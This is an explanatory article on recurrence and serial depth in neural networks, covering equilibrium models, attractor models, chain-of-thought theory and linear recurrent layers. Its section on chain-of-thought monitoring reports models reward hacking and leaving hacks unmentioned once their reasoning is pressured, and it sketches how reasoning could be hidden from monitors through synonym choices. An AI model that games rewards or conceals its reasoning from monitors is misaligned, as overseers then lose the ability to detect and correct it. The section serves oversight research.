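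Their recurrent network had a single processing layer, which it updated up to eight times, with each unit exchanging signals with nearby units. It solved all three versions with almost no loss of accuracy on the longest paths. Of the settings they tried, it needed at least four updates for paths of 6 dashes, six for 9 and eight for 14. Linsley and colleagues suggest that activity spreads along the path from one end while the network suppresses the distractors. *Stable and expressive recurrent vision models* (2020) likewise describes recurrent networks solving a variant of the task by tracing the path step by step.

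Linsley and colleagues also trained 15 small feedforward networks with one, three or five layers and up to ten times as many weights. The one-layer networks did no better than chance on paths of 9 or 14 dashes. Only one of the five-layer networks came close to solving the longest version.

Much bigger feedforward networks did solve it. The 152-layer version of ResNet, a family of deep image classifiers, succeeded, while the 18- and 50-layer versions failed. It had nearly 1,000 times as many weights as the recurrent network and learned more slowly. Three networks built to label every pixel in an image also succeeded. They had 200 to 400 times as many weights as the recurrent network, and one learned almost as quickly.

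The Pathfinder experiment shows that a small network can do by repeating its computation what the tested feedforward networks did only with far more weights. It doesn't rule out path tracing by feedforward networks, because following a path is close to graph connectivity, for which logarithmic depth is enough.

Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte think the point of recurrence is to reuse connections. A brain has to grow and power each connection and set its strength from limited experience or from instructions in the genome, so it gains by reusing the ones it has. For example, there are too many possible contours to store a template for each, but a network can piece together any of them by repeatedly applying one local rule, that two edges probably belong together if they nearly line up. Early updates link the clearest pairs, and these links help to settle the doubtful ones.

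This argument is strong for brains and phones but weaker for data centres. Sharing weights saves storage but not computation, as Spoerer and colleagues' image classifier showed. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte also suggest that a network with fewer weights might generalise better from limited data, but concede that very large feedforward networks generalise surprisingly well.

### Deep equilibrium models

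Training is the main obstacle to using long loops in large networks. The usual method, backpropagation, works backwards through every step to find how each weight affected the error, so the computer has to store the values from every step. A loop that runs 100 times needs about 100 times the memory of one that runs once.

Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, avoided this by training only on the state where the loop settles. Instead of repeating the update, their model looks directly for a state z that satisfies

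z = f(z, x)

where x is the input and f is the block that would otherwise repeat. For the single unit that halves its value and adds the input, the equation is z = 0.5z + x. With x = 1, algebra gives z = 2 at once, the value that the updates 1, 1.5, 1.75 were slowly approaching. A real block has too many values for algebra by hand, so a numerical solver makes a guess, measures how far f moves it and uses the recent errors to choose a better guess. It stops when the movement is small enough or when it reaches a limit.

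The same equation gives the training signal. Write the unit's weight as w, so that z = wz + x, and increase w by a tiny amount dw. If z changes by dz, the two sides stay equal only if dz = w·dz + z·dw, and therefore

dz = z·dw / (1 − w)

With w = 0.5 and z = 2, the settled value rises four times as fast as the weight, so raising w to 0.51 moves z to about 2.04. The calculation uses only the final value of z, so the computer can discard the earlier guesses, and memory use no longer grows with the number of steps. In a full network, the 1 − w becomes a matrix that describes how a small change in each part of the state would affect the others, and the computer runs the solver again to do the division.

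Bai and colleagues used transformers and another type of sequence network for f, and tested the resulting equilibrium models on language modelling. The models predicted text as well as or slightly better than layered networks of similar size, with up to 88% less memory.

The method saves memory, but it requires f to settle quickly. The unit with w = 0.5 gets within 0.001 of its final value in 11 updates. With w = 0.9 it needs 88, and with w = 1 its value grows forever. In a trained network the number of updates also depends on the input, and *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes that harder inputs can need more iterations. In *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*, Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021) acknowledged that equilibrium models were slow, sensitive to design choices and sometimes unstable. They added a training penalty that pushes f towards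 faster settling, and reached roughly the speed and performance of ResNet-101, a popular image classifier. The accuracy of the training signal also depends on the accuracy of the solution. According to *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025), an accurate solution takes many solver steps, so the extra time partly offsets the benefit of saving memory.

### Attractor models for language and puzzles

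Equilibrium models usually start their solver from zeros. The attractor model in *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) instead starts from a guess at the output, produced by an ordinary transformer. A smaller transformer block then refines the guess until it stops changing. The block receives the original guess at every step. When it did not, only 12% of tokens settled within the step limit, compared with 99.7% when it did. The design builds on a finding that the hidden states of looped language models mostly approach fixed points by themselves.

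For language, they trained models with 140 million to 770 million weights on educational web text and compared them with ordinary transformers and Parcae, a looped language model, at the same sizes and with the same data. The table gives results for the largest size, plus an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion weights trained on twice as much text. Lambada tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and the two CORE scores each combine several benchmarks.

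| Model | Perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) | Lambada perplexity (lower is better) | CORE | CORE-Extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 770M | 13.08 | 22.37 | 22.42 | 14.20 |
| Parcae, 770M | 12.49 | 19.71 | 25.07 | 15.19 |
| Attractor model, 770M | 12.09 | 15.21 | 26.83 | 15.42 |
| Transformer, 1.3B | 11.95 | 17.26 | 25.45 | 15.90 |

The attractor model beat both other models of its own size on every measure, and its training took 25–31% less computation than Parcae's across the three sizes. The abstract's claim that it "outperforms" the 1.3-billion-weight transformer is true for Lambada and CORE, but the bigger transformer did better on the other two measures.

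These gains are poor evidence for deliberation, because the trained language models hardly use the solver. Their quality peaked after a single refinement step, and skipping refinement lowered it only slightly. The first transformer had learned to predict the state that the solver would have reached, which Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call equilibrium internalization. The refinement loop seems to have helped mainly during training, and the trained model is close to a feedforward network. Parcae, by contrast, kept improving until about eight repetitions.

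The puzzle experiments test settling more directly, since no separate transformer makes the first guess. The model solves for a state, then starts another round of solving from that state. The researchers trained it on about 1,000 examples each of very hard Sudokus and large mazes, and it had to produce the whole solution at once. They compared it with HRM and TRM, two small networks that refine an answer repeatedly.

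| Model | Weights | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 27M | 0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27M | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| TRM | 7M | 74.7% | 85.3% |
| TRM | 27M | 0% | 0% |
| Attractor model | 7M | 54.3% | 46.7% |
| Attractor model | 27M | 91.4% | 93.1% |

The 27-million-weight attractor model has the best scores, but at 7 million weights TRM is well ahead. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad attribute the difference in scaling to the fixed-point objective, which they think restrains larger networks. DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini all scored 0% in the same comparison. These language models date from early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what frontier models can do in late 2026.

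### Constraints and arguments

Sudoku suits a network that settles. The digit in each cell restricts the other cells in its row, column and box, no cell has to be solved first, and a finished grid is correct if it satisfies all the constraints. Interpreting an image is similar. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe recurrent connections that let incompatible interpretations compete and compatible ones support each other until one overall interpretation prevails.

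The steps of an argument have an order, which settling tends to discard. Deep equilibrium models save memory because their training signal doesn't depend on the route to the solution. Ackley and colleagues treated the same property as an advantage of Boltzmann machines, whose final probabilities don't depend on the path taken to reach them. Hopfield tried to make his network step through patterns in sequence by adding asymmetric weights that pushed it from each stored pattern towards the next. He couldn't get sequences longer than four patterns, and the network didn't follow even those faithfully. This is weak evidence about modern trained networks, but it shows how a network built to settle into stable states can be hard to move from one to the next.

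A network that settles can preserve the order of a sequence if its state has room for every step. For the eight cup swaps, the network could have eight slots, one for each row, with each slot required to equal the slot above with one swap applied. If all the slots update together, the first is correct after one update, the second after two and the last after eight, so the settled state contains the whole history. Bai and colleagues proved a similar result for equilibrium models in general. Stacking two of them adds no power, because a single larger model can hold both states and settle them together.

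But the cup network needs one slot for each step, and it takes as many updates as following the swaps one by one. Its designer also has to choose the number of slots in advance, whereas a system that writes its reasoning down can add lines as it goes. A network could still work through a long argument by settling, but none of these experiments tests whether it can learn to lay out the steps across slots in this way.

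The attractor model's state is always a guess at the output, so software can translate every intermediate state into probabilities for the next token. This would let an overseer watch the answer change as the model settles. But the guesses don't include reasons for the answer, and in the trained language models the first guess is already close to the final one.

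## Chain of thought: a feedforward network that rereads its own words

A language model that reasons in writing keeps its steps in order, which a settling network tends not to do. Suppose a model follows the eight cup swaps by writing down the row after each one, with one forward pass per token. It picks a token at the top of the stack, such as the B that begins the first new row, and the next pass takes in that B at the first layer. By the second swap, the lowest layers can read the whole first new row just as they read the question, even though much higher layers computed it.

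An ordinary transformer can pass information from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the text it writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes each written token "as a kind of recurrent state".

### How much a token carries

Each token the network feeds back to itself carries far less information than a hidden state can hold. A choice among 2ᵏ options carries at most k bits, so a token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most log₂ 200,000, or about 17.6 bits. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, about 3,700 times as many.

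Both figures are upper limits. Ordinary text is predictable, so a typical token carries far fewer than 17.6 bits, and the numbers in a hidden state are partly redundant. The text also accumulates, and every later pass can read all of it.

Whether the channel can carry enough information depends on the intermediate result. The five cups have 120 possible orders, which takes 6.9 bits, so a single token could encode the whole order. But a model weighing several readings of a sentence can't easily pass on how likely each one is, because it has to output particular words. Some designs therefore feed back a vector instead of a word, which loses the readable record.

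### What more steps make possible

Theorists have worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of tokens it can write before it answers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, turned a circuit into a chain of thought with one token per gate. For example, a circuit that outputs 1 only when x is 0 and y is 1 has a NOT gate, which reads x, and an AND gate, which reads y and the NOT gate's output. If x is 0 and y is 1, the transformer writes 1 for the NOT gate. On the next pass, attention fetches y and the 1 it wrote, the feedforward network combines them, and the transformer writes 1 for the AND gate.

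The transformer computes each gate in one pass through the same few layers. Once it has written a gate's value, that value is available at the first layer again, so a transformer of fixed depth can evaluate a circuit of any depth. A circuit with T gates needs about T tokens. But the position encodings, which mark where each token is, have to contain the circuit's wiring, so each input length needs its own network.

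Merrill and Sabharwal built a single network for all lengths by imitating a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. Each token records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find what a cell contains, the transformer looks back to the last step that wrote to it.

Looking back is awkward because attention computes averages. If the machine is at cell 3, its average move is 0.3 after 10 steps but 0.15 after 20, so the same cell gives different averages. The transformer pairs each average with 1 divided by the number of steps, which gives (0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.05). These pairs point in the same direction, so layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, makes them identical by rescaling them to the same length. The proof assumes slightly unusual versions of attention and layer normalisation.

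The table combines the main results of both papers for transformers with a fixed number of layers.

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Every regular language, including the cup problem |
| About n² | Whether one-way links lead from one point of a graph to another |
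| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, which computers can solve in polynomial time |

Li and colleagues explain why a logarithmic number of tokens adds so little. If each token is a 0 or a 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains of ten tokens. A circuit can contain a copy of the transformer for each possible chain, run all the copies at once and keep the one whose chain matches what the transformer would have written. For an input of length n, log₂ n tokens require only n copies, so the circuit's size stays polynomial and its depth constant. Merrill and Sabharwal proved a looser limit, but they too knew of no concrete problem where so few tokens would help.

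A looped transformer does much more with log n repetitions than chain of thought does with log n tokens, because each repetition updates a whole vector at every position, whereas a written token adds one symbol. For 1,024 swaps, the loop needs ten repetitions and the written method needs about a thousand rows. A chain with a polynomial number of tokens can require n² or n³ forward passes, which Merrill and Sabharwal think is probably impractical for a large model.

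### Shallow transformers on serial problems

These proofs show that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, Li and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on four problems:

- adding numbers and keeping the remainder, for example after division by 7
- combining a sequence of shuffles of five objects, as in the cup problem
- squaring a number again and again, keeping the remainder after division by a prime
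- working out the output of a logic circuit

The addition is easy to do in parallel, while theorists believe the other three are serial.

Li and colleagues trained some transformers to give only the answer and others to write out the intermediate results first. Written steps also give a network more to learn from, which could by itself explain an improvement. They therefore added a "hint" condition, in which the training labels included every intermediate result but the transformer could not read its own predictions back.

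On the shuffles, accuracy without written steps mostly stayed around 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five positions. Only the transformers with written steps solved the task well. On all three serial problems, written steps beat both hints and direct answers, and the gap was largest for the shallowest networks. On addition, shallow transformers with hints did well at moderate lengths, although written steps still helped on long inputs. These results fit the theory, and the hint condition makes it hard to attribute the gains to richer training data.

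The experiments are less informative about where good steps come from. Li and colleagues designed every chain by hand and, to save computation, tested the written condition by showing the transformer the correct chain and checking whether it predicted every token. This setup measures how well a network carries out a known procedure, but a language model facing a new problem must also find the procedure.

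### From a prompt to a trained habit

In 2022, Wei and colleagues showed that large language models solve more problems when the prompt contains examples worked out in steps. Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect by adding "let's think step by step" to the prompt. When Wei and colleagues had a model write an equally long row of dots instead of reasoning, it did no better than when it answered directly. Li and colleagues' theory explains this, since identical dots carry no intermediate results back to the first layer.

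Developers then made written reasoning part of training. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. Reinforcement learning trains such a model by rewarding good final answers, which strengthens whatever reasoning tends to lead to them.

### Where written steps help and where they hurt

Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, ran three open models on five standard tests, with and without written steps. Without written steps, the models could write only a short answer, up to 32 tokens on most tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first without and then with the steps.

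| Test | Qwen-2.5, 7B | Llama-3.1, 8B | Qwen-2.5, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval (writing short programs) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

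Written steps added 54 to 68 percentage points on mathematics and almost nothing on the knowledge tests. Sprague and colleagues had earlier found the same split within MMLU, in an analysis that Kurtulush discusses. About 95% of the gain there came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response.

Mathematics differs from science quizzes in many ways besides depth, so comparisons within a single test are more informative. As questions required more dependent steps, accuracy fell steadily when the models answered without written steps but stayed about the same when they wrote the steps out. That fits the idea that written steps make up for missing layers. But Kurtulush acknowledges that the high ARC scores may partly reflect questions the models saw in training.

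Chen, Peng and Wu's theorem, an unconditional limit on chains of lookup tables, inspired the study but can't directly explain its results. For the smallest of these models, the limit takes effect only for prompts longer than about 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens. The study's questions were at most a few thousand tokens long.

The programming results are harder to interpret. Writing out steps lowered the 7-billion-weight Qwen model's score by almost 29 points but raised the 32-billion-weight model's by 23. Without written steps, the smaller model also outscored the larger one, an odd result which suggests that the wording of the prompt or the format of the answers affected the scores.

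Adding steps never shrinks the set of problems that some transformer can solve, so any loss of accuracy must come from what trained models write in those steps. *SyntaxBench* (2026) measured a loss on character-level tasks such as checking for palindromes. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.952 without its thinking mode and 0.886 with it, while Gemma4-31B scored almost the same either way. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker really wants. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where the model sometimes started with the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one.

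A model that rereads its own reasoning takes in its mistakes along with its useful results. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that had a search tool but never searched for a document because it had wrongly reasoned that the document was unavailable. In other cases, the model did a calculation in its reasoning and got it wrong, although it used a code tool correctly when it did not think first.

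Written reasoning helps with a fairly consistent set of tasks. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark on which extra reasoning generally helped with algorithms, graphs, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games, but did little for factual recall. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites work in which written steps hurt performance at picking up an unstated grammar, describing faces and learning rules with exceptions.

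Serial depth doesn't explain everything, though. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on working out what people in a story believe. More reasoning effort made no significant difference on the easier tests, and longer thinking hurt performance on the most complex ones. Following beliefs about other people's beliefs seems to need more steps, so longer thinking should have helped if serial depth were the whole explanation. Most of these studies used small or open models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may handle such tasks better.

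### Necessity and propensity

Because long reasoning has to pass through text, overseers can read part of it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, recommends that developers monitor this reasoning and try to preserve their ability to do so. It proposes automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought and flag suspicious passages, so that people or other software can block or review the model's next action.

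Their first claim, about necessity, is that a transformer cannot do a sufficiently long serial task without using its chain of thought as working memory. If serious misbehaviour, such as sabotage that has to escape detection, takes long planning, some of that planning has to appear in the text. Their second claim, about propensity, is that models tend to write out reasoning even when they could do it silently. For example, models that exploited a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack" in their reasoning, although they may not have needed to.

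A model's propensity to write out its reasoning is useful now but easy to lose, since it is only a habit. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, GPT-4o read the reasoning of another language model, o3-mini, during programming tasks and looked for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in how the task is scored. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone, and it worked even though GPT-4o was the weaker model.

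Necessity is more robust because it depends on the architecture, but it only requires information to pass through the text, not that a person can understand it. For example, a model tracking the cups could write an innocent-looking paragraph that contains seven choices between two synonyms, which give 128 combinations, enough to encode any of the 120 orders of the row. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly avoid private codes because they learned how to use words from human writing.

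Short reasoning also doesn't have to be written out. In Kurtulush's tests, the largest model solved 39.9% of the school maths problems, which take two to eight operations each, without written steps. Korbak and colleagues expect models to solve a wider range of problems this way as they improve. They also admit that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work.

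The main objection to monitoring is that written reasoning can be unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. A model might choose an answer because the question contains a hint, then write a justification that never mentions the hint. This is a serious problem for the propensity claim, because on an easy question the text may not affect the answer. One way to check is to alter the written steps and see whether the answer changes.

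When a task can't be done without the written steps, those steps must contain information the model uses. But the model may still leave out its motives, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of thought can look harmless while the incriminating reasoning stays in the hidden state. They therefore treat monitoring the chain of thought as one layer of safety among several. A chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence that a model is safe, though a flagged passage is still good reason to investigate.

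### How training changes what models write

Readability depends on training as well as architecture. If training rewards only the final answer, nothing directly pushes a model to make its reasoning look good. Korbak and colleagues worry that rewards for short or inoffensive reasoning could teach a model to leave things out. Pressure on the final answer can also affect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Even without pressure on how the reasoning looks, very long training for correct answers could make the text less like ordinary English.

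Google published a measured example in October 2026. The company analysed a small training run, which was not part of any production model, to estimate how training affects a model's chain of thought. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

| Measure | Change over the run |
|---|---|
| Frequency of words related to hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
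| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

An overseer who counted suspicious words would have thought the model was improving while its solutions were getting worse. If the 26% rise reflects the true number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at a roughly constant rate, which Google takes as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. Under that pressure, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end, but this was one small run, and a longer one might have lowered that share further.

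Developers can also expose written reasoning to training pressure by accident. According to the forum post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

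A model that can control what it writes in its chain of thought might also hide its reasoning deliberately. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro shows more of this control than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark created after Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro.

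## Recurrence along the text: from LSTM to hybrid language models

When a model writes out its reasoning, it forms a loop through the text, because each token it writes becomes part of its next input. Before the transformer, most neural language models instead had a loop inside the network, reading one token at a time and carrying a hidden state from each token to the next. These updates have to happen in order, which makes training slow. Slow training is a large part of why transformers replaced these networks, and why recurrence has returned to large language models mostly in a restricted form.

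### The LSTM

Backpropagation through time trains a recurrent network on text by unrolling it into one layer per token and running backpropagation through the result. It works badly over long distances. In the single unit that halves its value and adds the input, a token's contribution halves at every later token, so after 20 tokens about a millionth of it is left. The training signal shrinks by the same factor on its way back, so training barely adjusts the weights that handled the early token, which is called the vanishing gradient problem. A weight above 1 makes the signal grow instead. Multiplying by 1.1 at each of 100 tokens enlarges it almost 14,000 times.

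Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a solution in 1997, the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. In its now standard form it keeps a second state, the cell c, and updates it by

c(t) = f × c(t−1) + i × g

Here g is new information from the current token. The forget gate f and the input gate i are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old cell to keep and how much of g to add. A third gate, o, controls what the cell passes on: h(t) = o × tanh(c(t)), where tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The network computes all three gates from the current token and the previous h.

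In "The keys to the old cabinet by the door are missing", an LSTM cell can record that the subject is plural when it reaches "keys", then keep its forget gate f near 1 and its input gate i near 0 until the verb. With f at 0.99, 37% of the stored value remains after 100 tokens, as does the same share of the training signal that passes back through the cell.

In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network of fixed size can simulate any Turing machine, and so can compute anything a computer can. The network in their proof stores its memory in the digits of a number. In a simplified version, a stack of bits 1, 0, 1 becomes the binary fraction 0.101. To put another 1 on top, the network halves the number and adds ½, which gives 0.1101. One unit can hold an unlimited stack this way, but only if its value has unlimited precision. The network must also keep updating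 for as long as the simulated machine runs. An LSTM that uses 16-bit numbers and updates once per token meets neither condition.

A nonlinear recurrence is still powerful under more modest assumptions. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, proved that one layer with about log n bits per number can solve a version of graph connectivity in which every point has at most one outgoing link and the links arrive in order. The layer only has to store which point it has reached. This problem is as hard as any in L, so it is probably beyond a fixed-depth transformer.

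### Parallel training against serial power

In 2017 Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer, which first overtook recurrent networks in machine translation. Attention links any two positions directly, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through every token between them. Speed mattered at least as much, because the whole text is available during training and a transformer can process all positions of a layer at once. To read 65,536 tokens, a 32-layer transformer works through 32 layers in order, while a single LSTM layer needs 65,536 successive updates because each one uses the previous hidden state h. Graphics processors do thousands of calculations simultaneously, and an LSTM leaves much of that capacity idle.

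Parallel training and serial power conflict, because extra hardware can't shorten a chain of dependent steps. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues estimate the cost by comparing circuits whose gates take two inputs. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, a transformer needs a depth proportional to log n, or 16 to 20. A nonlinear recurrent network with log n bits of precision probably needs log² n, or 256 to 400, which makes it 16 to 20 times slower even with unlimited processors. ("Probably" because nobody has ruled out a shallower circuit for every problem in L.)

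This advantage applies only to text that already exists. A transformer also has to generate new text one token at a time, and its KV cache grows with every token, while a recurrent network only has to read a state of fixed size.

Engineers have also found ways to train nonlinear recurrent networks faster. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* describes a method that approximates the nonlinear recurrence with a linear one, solves that in parallel and repeats until the answer is exact, much as an equilibrium model's solver improves its guesses. *ParaRNN* (2025) reports that classical recurrent networks trained in parallel at scale performed competitively with modern designs, without losing training efficiency. Other work found that the repeated approximation takes about log² n time when the network's behaviour is predictable, which agrees with the theoretical estimate. Nonlinearity is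 still a barrier to parallel training, but a lower one in practice than the LSTM's history suggests.

### Linear recurrences

Most recent designs accept a restriction instead. They make the update linear in the state, which means that each token may only multiply the old state by something and add something:

h(t) = a(t) × h(t−1) + b(t)

Both a and b can depend on the token in complicated ways, but not on h. Two such updates always combine into one update of the same form. For the halving unit with an input of 1, one step turns h into 0.5h + 1, two steps turn it into 0.25h + 1.5, and four turn it into 0.0625h + 1.875. The computer can work these out without knowing h, so it can combine the updates for a whole text in a tree, as with the swapped cups. If a tanh surrounds each update, two updates no longer combine into one of the same form, so the computer can't use the tree.

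When the state has many numbers, *a* becomes a matrix, and the structure of the matrix determines how much computation is needed. For a state of 100 numbers, combining two full matrices by the ordinary method takes a million multiplications. Combining two diagonal matrices, which multiply each number in the state only by its own factor, takes 100.

*Mamba* (2023) introduced the best-known diagonal design. For one number in the state, its update is

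h(t) = exp(−Δ(t) × c) × h(t−1) + Δ(t) × k(t) × x(t)

where c is a positive constant set by training, and Δ(t), which is also positive, and k(t) are computed from the current token. A large Δ wipes the old value and writes a new one, while a small Δ leaves the old value almost untouched. This resembles the LSTM's gates, except that the previous state has no influence on them. The computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, and Mamba's results on real data kept improving up to a million tokens.

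### Flipping a bit

Suppose a state h must record whether a light is off (0) or on (1), and each token "1" toggles the light. The update for "1", h → ah + b, must send 0 to 1 and 1 to 0. Sending 0 to 1 requires b = 1, and sending 1 to 0 requires a + b = 0, so a must be −1. In Mamba, a is an exponential, which is never negative, so Mamba cannot make this update.

The table shows what happens with a = −1 and with a value that Mamba allows.

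| Presses | Correct state | a = −1, b = 1 | a = 0.5, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.875 |

With a = 0.5, the state approaches 2, and after about a dozen presses a 16-bit number is too imprecise to show whether the number of presses is odd or even. With a = 1, the state would count the presses, but the count eventually exceeds what any fixed precision can represent exactly.

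Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, proved that this holds for linear recurrent networks in general. An eigenvalue of a matrix is the factor by which it scales a direction that it doesn't turn. With fixed precision and any finite number of layers, such a network can solve the switch problem at every length only if some layer's matrix has a negative or complex eigenvalue. To fix this in Mamba, they replace each factor s, which lies between 0 and 1, with 2s − 1, which lies between −1 and 1, and this adds no computation.

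### The delta rule

A diagonal update can flip one number, but it can't exchange two, because nothing moves between positions in the state. DeltaNet allows some movement. Its state is a matrix S that works like a lookup table, in which multiplying S by a key vector k returns the value stored under that key. For each token, the network looks up what S currently returns for k, compares it with the new value v and corrects a fraction β of the difference:

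S(t) = S(t−1) + β(v − S(t−1)k)kᵀ = S(t−1)(I − βkkᵀ) + βvkᵀ

Here k has length 1, I is the identity matrix, which leaves S unchanged when multiplied by it, and kkᵀ is the matrix of products of every pair of entries of k. The update is still linear in S, and *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) introduced an algorithm for training it in parallel. Gated DeltaNet also multiplies the old state by a number α between 0 and 1 at each token, so old entries fade. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) gives each key dimension its own α, so it can forget some features faster than others.

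DeltaNet multiplies the old state's component along k by 1 − β and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged. Since β lies between 0 and 1, the update can shrink or erase that component but cannot reverse its sign. Take a state with two slots, (1, 0), and the key k = (1, −1)/√2. With β = 1, the matrix I − kkᵀ averages the slots and gives (½, ½), which no longer shows which slot held the 1. If we double β, as Grazzi and colleagues propose, the matrix becomes I − 2kkᵀ and swaps the slots, giving (0, 1). With five slots, the same update can perform any of the cup swaps, using one token per swap.

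### State tracking in trained networks

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, had already proved that Mamba and its predecessor S4, like fixed-depth transformers, can solve only problems in TC0. Mamba has this limit because multiplying its diagonal matrices amounts to multiplying ordinary numbers, where order doesn't matter, and threshold circuits can do that in constant depth. They then trained networks to combine sequences of the 60 even shuffles of five objects and recorded the fewest layers that reached 90% accuracy at each length. An ordinary recurrent network needed only one layer at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, and transformers always needed at least as many as the other two. All three also needed extra layers on an easier order-sensitive puzzle that lies within TC0, so part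 of the difficulty seems to come from training.

Grazzi and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 40 to 256. A score of 0 means random guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy. The sLSTM is a recent nonlinear variant of the LSTM. The second task is modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division.

| Network | Odd or even number of 1s | Remainder arithmetic without brackets |
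|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| sLSTM | 1.000 | 0.787 |
| Mamba, original | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba, negative values allowed | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet, original | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet, negative values allowed | 1.000 | 0.971 |

The reported results are the best of three runs, so they show what training can achieve but not how reliably. On sequences of swaps of five objects, a single modified DeltaNet layer learned the task fully, while five layers of the original stayed accurate only slightly beyond the training length. Every model failed before length 30 on sequences of arbitrary shuffles, which can move all five objects at once. When each shuffle was spread over four tokens, a five-layer modified DeltaNet stayed accurate up to about 50 shuffles, because the linear update can do only a limited amount of rearranging per token and the extra tokens compensate for that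 limit.

Merrill, Jiang and colleagues trained networks on the ordered graph problem with up to 100 points and tested them on up to 300. All the designs did well at the training sizes, but on the larger graphs only the nonlinear recurrent network stayed near perfect, while DeltaNet, Mamba and the transformer got much worse. The linear restriction therefore seems to hurt performance, at least on a problem chosen to expose this weakness.

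### Why production models mix the two

Recurrent layers are weak at exact recall because a fixed-size state can't hold an arbitrarily long list, whereas attention can return to any token in the cache. Since 2024, developers have therefore built hybrids with both recurrent and attention layers.

The main attraction of recurrent layers is that they use less memory on long texts. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that one full attention layer in a 7-billion-weight model stores 512 MiB at 32,000 tokens, or 128 MiB in a common memory-saving version. A gated DeltaNet layer, which is recurrent, stores 1.05 MiB at any length.

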